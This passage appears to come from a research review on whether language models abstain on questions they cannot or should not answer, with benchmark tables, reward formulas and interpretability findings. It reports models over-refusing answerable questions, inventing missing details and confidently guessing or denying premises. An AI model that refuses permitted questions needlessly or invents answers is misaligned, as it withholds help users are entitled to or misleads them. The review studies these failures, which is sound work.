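For example, nobody can calculate how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. A stale question is closer to ParaRel's questions because it has a right answer, which people may know, but the model's training ended too early to include it. AbstentionBench's labels are the same for every model, unlike R-Tuning's, and it has no category for older facts that a particular model never learned.

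Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention if it says "I don't know," expresses uncertainty, or points out what makes the question unanswerable. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged the replies. It was right on 88% of a human-labeled sample, so small differences between the tested models are not reliable.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A second score, precision, falls when a model abstains on answerable questions. Precision was generally high, so the models' main failing was answering when they should have abstained.

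The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. No model did best on every dataset. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these results do not describe current systems.

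On mathematics problems with missing information, models that got more answers right also abstained more often when they should have. On stale questions, the more accurate models abstained less often when they should have. This may be because a model that is good at arithmetic detects when a number is missing, while a model with better recall is more likely to recall an outdated answer.

### Reasoning models

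Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 family and a 32-billion-parameter model called s1 with similar models that had no reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, although the researchers had expected that writing out steps might help a model notice a missing fact. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasized.

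The models often invented the missing details. Some expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. Letting a model write more steps made it more accurate on answerable reasoning problems but generally worse at abstaining.

Another test points to training as a cause. Tülu 3 is a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Together, the stages improved abstention overall, but not on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, made abstention worse. A model gains nothing by refusing during this stage if every problem has an answer.

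There is fairly good evidence that reasoning training did harm in these models, but two pairs of models are too few to show that it always does. Their training could have included unanswerable problems. A carefully written instruction in the prompt also improved abstention, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that it helped models understand uncertainty better.

### Training on both kinds of question

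In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) added unanswerable questions to reasoning training. They first trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 worked examples based on datasets from AbstentionBench, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of roughly 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable questions. When a question had no answer, the model was supposed to say "I don't know" and explain why.

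Apart from a reward for using the right format, the scoring was as follows:

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A second language model compared each explanation with a reference. For example, if a problem requires computing x² + y but never defines y, the explanation has to identify y as the missing value.

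These are the test results, in percent. The first three columns come from Abstain-Test, which the team built from the same groups of datasets as the worked examples, plus held-out questions from the reinforcement-learning dataset.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | SelfAware: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 82.3 |
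| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 91.4 |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | – |
| Without the penalty for wrong refusals | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 63.8 |

Before training, Qwen refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones on Abstain-Test. Yet it refused 82.3% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, more than either of the much larger DeepSeek models. Liang and colleagues also left out SelfAware's answerable questions, so this score has the same weakness as R-Tuning's.

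Training made a large difference on Abstain-Test. Afterward, the model refused unanswerable questions 48 percentage points more often than answerable ones, about the same gap as DeepSeek-V3. The improvement was smaller on Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training, where the gap grew from 15 to 23 points. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over, but much of it depended on familiar kinds of questions.

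Without unanswerable questions in its training, the model almost never refused, but it got 67.5% of answerable questions right, ten points more than Abstain-R1. Liang and colleagues write that their method preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true compared with the original Qwen, but reasoning training without unanswerable questions improved accuracy more.

Removing the penalty for wrong refusals raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions to 82.4%, the highest in the table. It also raised the rate on answerable questions to 36.2%, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. The penalty mainly made the model refuse less often, without making it much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked the version without the penalty first.

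### A reward that discourages admitting ignorance

Abstain-R1 handles gaps in a model's knowledge very differently from R-Tuning. If a question has an answer, Abstain-R1's reward is 0 for a wrong guess and −1 for "I don't know". A model that recognizes a ParaRel question as answerable but doesn't know the fact would therefore score higher by guessing.

The effect is clearer with a little algebra. Let u be the probability that a question has no answer, and p the probability that the model would answer correctly if it has one. Even if the model can explain its refusal correctly whenever one is due, the expected rewards are

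refuse: u − (1 − u)

answer: (1 − u) × p

Refusing is better only if

u > (1 + p) ÷ (2 + p)

A model with no chance of answering correctly (p = 0) should answer unless the probability that the question has no answer exceeds one half. If the model would certainly answer correctly, this threshold rises to two thirds. Lack of knowledge lowers the threshold, but it never justifies refusing when the model is sure that an answer exists.

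The share of answerable questions that the model got wrong fell from 32% to 22%, mainly because it got more right. The model still refused about a fifth of answerable questions. The test counts all of these as false refusals, but some may have been sensible because the model would have answered wrongly. Zhang and colleagues' scoring for R-Tuning would have counted those as successes.

A model's explanations help show whether it refused a question because it recognized the problem. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters refused 47.2% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test but correctly explained the problem in only 2.3%. When Liang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, it refused about as often but correctly explained the problem in 36.7%. Much of the original failure therefore came from not being shown what kind of reply to give. Abstain-R1 correctly explained the problem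 in 55.1% of the questions, or about four fifths of those it refused.

### Is there one mechanism for refusal?

Nguyen and colleagues looked inside models for the parts that influence whether they answer or abstain. They studied ten models, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three datasets. KUQ contains questions without supporting text. SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several facts from different documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of the necessary documents.

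The researchers began with the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

Δ = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins a refusal

Seventeen tokens counted as refusals, including "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know". The model leans toward answering if Δ is zero or more and toward refusing if Δ is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

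Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did carry some information about whether an answer was available. But it was still zero or more for 27% of them. The averages across the ten models differ by dataset:

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions where Δ favored answering | Answerable questions where Δ favored refusing |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
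| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |

The models were too cautious when they had to combine documents and less cautious on the other two datasets, so making them uniformly more or less willing to refuse would not correct all three.

Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for those that mattered most. They considered both feed-forward networks and attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. They attached an adjustable gate to each promising component and trained the gates to raise Δ for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. Components whose gates resisted the pressure became part of what they called the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

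Every model had such a circuit, containing a median of 5.2% of the model's components. The team divided these into "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" components and found that the commitment-promoting ones generally appeared in earlier layers. In their account, a model builds up a tendency to answer, and the later push toward abstention is often too weak to reverse it.

The researchers call a component abstention-promoting if it raises Δ more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, even if it pushes toward an answer in both cases. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of cases changed from refusing to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. The models also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so these components seem to help a model make that distinction rather than simply push it toward answering.

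### How much the circuit shows about sharing

The same components influenced Δ in all three datasets, which is some evidence for a shared mechanism. But Nguyen and colleagues pooled the datasets when they chose candidate components, so their method favored a common circuit. A stronger test would find a separate circuit for each dataset and measure how much the circuits overlap.

Transfer to new datasets is better evidence. The team trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable, then applied it to SelfAware and to HotpotQA questions with misleading documents. The classifier beat the sign of Δ in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 6.9 points. Its accuracy on SelfAware was 73% to 80%, which is modest because calling every question answerable would score 69% on the full dataset. Some of its success could also come from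 differences in style between answerable and unanswerable questions.

The way Nguyen and colleagues label replies also makes the circuit harder to interpret. In one SQuAD example, the passage says that many of Labour's key figures did not return to parliament, but the question asks whose key figures did. A Ministral model replied that Labour's did not return. The researchers counted this reply as a failure to abstain, although it corrects the false premise. Under AbstentionBench's broader definition, it could count as an abstention.

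Most importantly for ParaRel, the study excludes wrong answers to questions that have answers. It compares different reasons an answer can be unavailable, but never compares questions that have no answer with questions about ordinary facts the model does not know, so it cannot show whether the same circuit handles both.

### How far the two abilities overlap

The two kinds of abstention probably share the last step, in which a model refuses instead of answering. This would explain why R-Tuning made models refuse so many unanswerable questions, and why changing the reward in Abstain-R1 altered refusals of both answerable and unanswerable questions. It would also explain why these gains so often come with over-refusal, as when models trained on ParaRel refused answerable questions from other datasets.

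To decline a ParaRel question, a model has to detect that it lacks a fact or that its likely answer is unreliable. But to reject the claim that mice catch cats, it has to use a fact it has learned. More knowledge therefore makes refusal less necessary on ParaRel, but can make it easier to reject a false claim. Questions about invented names share something with both cases, because the model has no stored answer and no answer exists.

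ParaRel's simple questions would suit a direct comparison between questions a model can't answer and questions that have no answer. A tester could use the same wording to ask for the birthplaces of real people familiar to the model, real people unfamiliar to it, and invented people. If the model answered for the first group but refused equally often for the other two, unfamiliar names could explain both kinds of refusal. Adding questions with false premises about well-known people, such as what year a living person died, would test whether the model can also refuse when every name is familiar.

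## How do current models handle factual questions outside their knowledge?

The abstention results on ParaRel come from open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Testers now give leading models harder factual questions and count refusals separately from errors. The most accurate models get about two thirds right. They differ much more in how often they guess on the rest. Some guess at most of those questions, and others decline nearly all.

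### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024). One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. Human trainers wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time, and a second trainer answered it independently. The team kept a question only if the two trainers agreed and at least one of several answers from OpenAI's GPT models was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore difficult by design, perhaps unfairly so for models that share GPT's gaps.

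A language model compares each response with the recorded answer and gives it one of three grades:

- *Correct* means that the response contains the recorded answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Incorrect* means that the response contradicts the recorded answer, even if it hedges.
- *Not attempted* means that the response neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

The correct answer to the World Cup question is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is graded incorrect, so a model can't raise its score by listing several candidates.

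The main score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the right answers among all questions and the right answers among attempted questions. This simplifies to

F = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + questions attempted)

An extra guess adds 1 to the denominator of SimpleQA's F-score (F) and, with probability p, adds 2 to the numerator, so it raises the expected score when p is greater than about F/2. A model with an F of 0.6 gains from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right. The score therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

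In 2025, Lukas Haas and colleagues at Google published *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA. They found that the original had wrong answers, near-duplicates, and too many questions on some topics. They removed the duplicates, balanced the topics, and checked the recorded answers against sources that disagreed. They also gave the grading model clearer instructions, including how close a numerical answer has to be. Correcting the answers matters for abstention because a wrong recorded answer makes a model that knows the fact look overconfident.

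### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test with a stronger penalty for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to measure both recall and whether a model abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page, the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

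The company reports three measures:

accuracy = right ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (all questions − right)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. Refusals and partly right answers count as zero, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5.

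In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. These were the leaders on the new version, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The words in parentheses are settings for how much a model reasons before answering.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 |
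| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score but is not among the three most accurate entries. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate and comes third on net score. The published figures are enough to work out why the two rankings differ.

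Fable's accuracy is 68% and its net score is 46, so it must have answered 22% of questions wrongly. For Carbon, let r be the share it got right. Its net score makes the share of wrong answers r − 0.54, and its hallucination rate makes it 0.11 × (1 − r). Setting these equal gives an r of about 0.585. Per 1,000 questions, the two models compare roughly as follows:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
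|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 585 |
| Wrong | 220 | 45 |
| Declined or partly right | 100 | 370 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| SimpleQA's F-score, if applied here | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Fable gives 95 more right answers than Carbon and 175 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the two models score the same when a wrong answer loses 95/175, or about 0.54 points. Fable is the better choice for users who would set a smaller penalty, and Carbon for those who would set a larger one. Accuracy favors Fable and the net score favors Carbon, while the two would tie under SimpleQA's formula if partly right answers were counted as not attempted.

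### Reading the hallucination rate

Fable's hallucination rate of 69% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. It gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions. A model that knows more can have a higher hallucination rate without making more errors. For example, if two models each get 20% of questions wrong, but one gets 30% right and the other 70%, their rates are 29% and 67%.

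A low rate can also come from refusing almost everything. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%, and its name indicates that it has only about a billion parameters. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on the new version is more impressive, but Argon is outside the top three on net score. With so few errors, it could rank that low only if it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

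These measures also don't show which refusals were unnecessary. Carbon left 370 questions unanswered or partly answered, and it might have recalled the facts for some of them if it had been required to answer.

Different models have led on accuracy and net score since the benchmark's launch. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Grok 4 had been the most accurate model until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it by 14 points and also led on net score, with 13. Later, when GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, 17%.

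By September 2026, the best net score on the original questions had risen from 4.8 to 44 in under a year, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. This is strong evidence that leading models have become better at recalling facts, withholding wrong answers, or both. These scores are not directly comparable with scores on the version that removed the easy questions. Most models scored lower on that version, though Fable went from 43 to 46.

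At least one general ranking now includes a penalty for wrong answers, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine tests in the company's overall index.

### PopQA and Abstain-QA

PopQA, which Alex Mallen and colleagues built for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), resembles ParaRel more closely than SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience do because its questions come from Wikidata relations. It has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, such as occupation, composer and producer. Each entry also records the monthly views of the Wikipedia pages for its subject and object, a popularity measure that ParaRel lacks. Training data probably contains more about popular subjects than obscure ones, so page views give a rough estimate of whether a model had the chance to learn a fact, without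 relying on the model's own answers.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, took 100 PopQA questions from each of ten relations for their benchmark, Abstain-QA. They used PopQA's page-view counts to include equal numbers of well-known and obscure subjects. They added 1,000 exam questions from MMLU and wrote 900 about the scales of Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. Each question has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above", which is the correct choice in half of the questions because the team replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one.

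The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results, in percent, with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of the consequences of a wrong answer.

| Questions | Right when the answer is listed | Abstains when it is not | With warning: right | With warning: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 91.2 | 83.6 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| MMLU | 77.0 | 26.0 | 75.0 | 38.6 |
| Carnatic music | 48.0 | 32.8 | 42.6 | 50.8 |

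The warning made the model abstain more often on all three sets, but the model also gave slightly fewer right answers. When the team also told the model to reason step by step, it abstained on 59.0% of the MMLU questions that had no right option and answered 79.2% of the others correctly. In Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench, by contrast, training models to reason made them abstain less.

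Abstain-QA combines "I don't know" and "None of the above" into one option, but a test of knowledge should keep them separate. Choosing "None of the above" can require knowledge, because a model that knows who composed a piece can reject four other composers. A model that lacks the fact also has good reason to choose the combined option in both halves of the test, but the scoring counts this as a mistake whenever the right answer is listed. GPT-4 Turbo's 97.8% on PopQA may therefore show mainly that it knew the facts. Knowledge can't fully explain the model's results, since it did well on ordinary MMLU questions and still chose a wrong option in most of the altered ones.

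The six models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 Turbo had little room left to improve on the PopQA questions, so in this form they are probably too easy to show differences between current models.

### How the tests differ from ParaRel

| | ParaRel | PopQA | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Wikidata triples and fixed patterns | Wikidata triples and fixed templates | Human trainers | A language model working from academic and industry sources |
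| Answer | One recorded object, usually a name | A name, occupation or similar | One short, undisputed answer | A factual answer, which can be partly right |
| Difficulty | Moderate, with many guessable answers | Ranges from famous to obscure subjects | High, because GPT models had to fail | Specialist, without the questions that became too easy |
| Likely presence in training data | Very high for the facts, which come from Wikipedia | High for popular subjects, lower for obscure ones | Probable for the facts, and the questions are public | Probable for many facts, but some questions are private |
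| Wordings per fact | 8.63 on average, or one in the abstention version | One | One | One |

ParaRel is the only one of the four tests designed to ask for the same fact in many ways, which helps to separate missing facts from errors caused by a question's wording. But a current model may answer most of ParaRel's questions correctly, and a test of abstention needs questions that the model can't answer.

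Developers may accidentally train on published questions, which would raise a model's score above what it would get on new questions of the same kind. Artificial Analysis (2025) published only some of its questions, so scores on the public and private sets can be compared. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so publication has not noticeably inflated the scores. The same check is not possible for SimpleQA, PopQA and ParaRel, which have no private questions.

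### Questions that documents might answer

Many systems retrieve documents before the model answers, as Atlas does, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. Mallen and colleagues found that this helps with less popular facts, which models struggle to recall. It also changes when a model should abstain:

| | The model has stored the fact | The model has not stored the fact |
|---|---|---|
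| The documents contain the answer | Answer | Answer from the documents |
| The documents do not contain it | Answer from memory | Abstain |

If a model hasn't memorized the answer, it should now abstain only if the documents don't contain it either. It also has to judge whether a passage answers the question or is only about a similar subject.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested how models handle all four cases. They first asked each question 16 times without documents and sorted the questions into four categories using SliCK, a scheme from Gekhman and colleagues. They counted HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions as ones the model should answer and the rest as ones it should refuse. They then asked the questions again with ten passages, which were either all irrelevant or included one that contained the answer.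 To make the irrelevant passages hard to dismiss, they chose ones that resembled the question in wording and meaning.

The table gives results, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. "Over-refusal" is the share of should-answer questions that the model refused. "Overall" counts both right answers and justified refusals. R-Tuning here replaces the answers to unknown questions with refusals. The last row shows a variant that also puts irrelevant passages in the training prompts to train the model to ignore them.

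| Training | No passages: over-refusal | Overall | Ten irrelevant: over-refusal | Overall | One relevant: over-refusal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 42.7 | 35.5 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 86.3 |
| R-Tuning | 10.5 | 45.7 | 67.8 | 45.7 | 6.6 | 83.0 |
| With irrelevant passages | 3.9 | 48.7 | 27.0 | 62.0 | 17.1 | 78.7 |

Without passages, the original model refused none of the questions it should have answered. When given ten irrelevant passages, it refused more than a third of those questions, which it had previously answered from memory. After R-Tuning, it refused two thirds. Zhou and colleagues concluded that R-Tuning magnifies over-refusal.

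That is true by their labels, but the figures also support a more favorable reading of R-Tuning. With irrelevant passages, the original model answered half of the should-answer questions wrongly. R-Tuning cut the share of wrong answers to 18.4%, while the share of right answers was below a fifth both before and after. Most of the added refusals therefore seem to have replaced errors that the passages had caused. The model needed to ignore the passages, and R-Tuning did not make it any better at this. Training with irrelevant passages did, and the model then answered more than half of the should-answer questions correctly.

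When one of the ten passages contained the answer, the model with refusal training still refused 17.1% of the questions it should have answered. The model without any refusal training had the best overall score in this condition.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to decide from outside the model which source to trust. They measured how uncertain it was without passages and how much the passages changed this:

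ΔU = U(with passages) − U(without passages)

If the model is already confident without passages, the system uses its answer from memory. Otherwise, it uses ΔU to judge whether the passages have supplied the answer, and refuses only if neither source seems good enough. With ten irrelevant passages and no refusal training, the system scored 52.3% overall, compared with 43.7% for a single uncertainty threshold, and over-refusal fell from 77.0% to 28.2%. The team tested it mainly in this artificial case, where the passages never help, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

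### DeclineCraft

Zhou and colleagues had to infer what a model knows from its answers, as researchers do with ParaRel. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used dates instead in *DECLINECRAFT*, a benchmark about the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items and creatures. The retrieval documents are Minecraft Wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The benchmark has 700 questions that these pages answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only after that date.

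One of the 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B's response was that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B's response was that the item was not a recognized part of the game and would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without documents, produced a made-up value of 8.

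Thakur and colleagues count only replies like Gemma's as correct abstentions. They call Qwen's a "premise denial" because the model rejected an item that was merely missing from its training data. Qwen's claim would have been true in March 2025, but a model has no information about events after its training data ends. The prompt included no reminder that the game might have newer items, and adding one could have prevented some of these denials.

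To check that the models had not learned the new facts in training, the team asked the 300 questions without providing documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, with 19.8% correct. Its training data end before any of the new pages appeared, so it must have guessed by analogy with older items. No model without a published cut-off date did better, so the team found no evidence of leaked answers.

The researchers tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In ordinary retrieval, the system fetched five passages once, while in iterative retrieval the model could trigger up to two more rounds. The table gives averages.

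| | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
| Five passages, fetched once | 56.4% | 97.3% | 68.5% |
| Iterative retrieval | 46.4% | 97.9% | 69.3% |

Documents helped models abstain when they should and answer when they could. DeclineCraft's retriever found the right passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions, so models rarely had to recall a fact while faced with only irrelevant text. This is an important difference from the test by Zhou and colleagues, whose results may seem to conflict with these.

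Further searching made abstention worse and hardly improved accuracy. When asked for the types of a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B invented three without searching. After one search, it correctly abstained. After more searching, it found a page on the older Magma Cube, claimed that the two were the same creature, and described the Magma Cube instead. Fetching ten passages at once instead of five also reduced correct abstention, so the extra text may be as much a cause as the repeated searching.

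Each question begins with a short scene from the game, and these scenes tend to attract passages about familiar things. When the team removed them, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4% across ten models. Bare questions like ParaRel's may therefore make models look more cautious than they are in ordinary conversation.

Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models abstained more reliably. With one search, Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 71.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.6% for Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning. The study leaves out the largest commercial models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so its results don't show whether the pattern extends to them.

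Without documents, reasoning lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that can run with or without it. More than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials. Counting premise denials as abstentions would change the results for reasoning and for newer models, but the results for retrieval would hold.

### Models trained to abstain when they have documents

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models trained specifically to abstain. Two learned through Trust-Align to answer only from the supplied documents. The third, Abstain-R1, learned without documents.

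| Model, with one search | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 57.0% | – | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 35.7% | – | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

Trust-Align 7B abstained on nearly nine in ten unanswerable questions, but it also refused 401 of the 700 answerable ones. These refusals were poorly targeted, since the original model's accuracy on those 401 questions was 52.4%, not far below its 57.9% on all 700. Trust-Align 7B was also slightly less accurate on the questions it attempted than the original model was on those it attempted. Every untrained model attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions.

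The untrained 3B model abstained correctly on 35.7% of unanswerable questions without Abstain-R1's prompt template and 75.7% with it. Abstain-R1, which is trained and uses the template, reached 87.7%, so the template accounts for most of the rise. The researchers concluded that abstention training moved the models along the existing trade-off between answering and refusing, without improving on it.

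The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which followed its training to answer only from documents. That rule makes sense for a company that wants every answer to have a source. Thakur and colleagues separately told several models without this training to answer only from a single passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of answerable ones. When they could also use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

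Refusals are harder to score when models may answer from memory. For 9% of DeclineCraft's answerable questions, the retriever did not return the passage the question was written from. If no other retrieved passage contains the answer and the model doesn't know it, the model should abstain, but the scoring counts that refusal as a failure. To score these cases fairly, a tester would have to ask each model the same questions without documents, preferably in several wordings.
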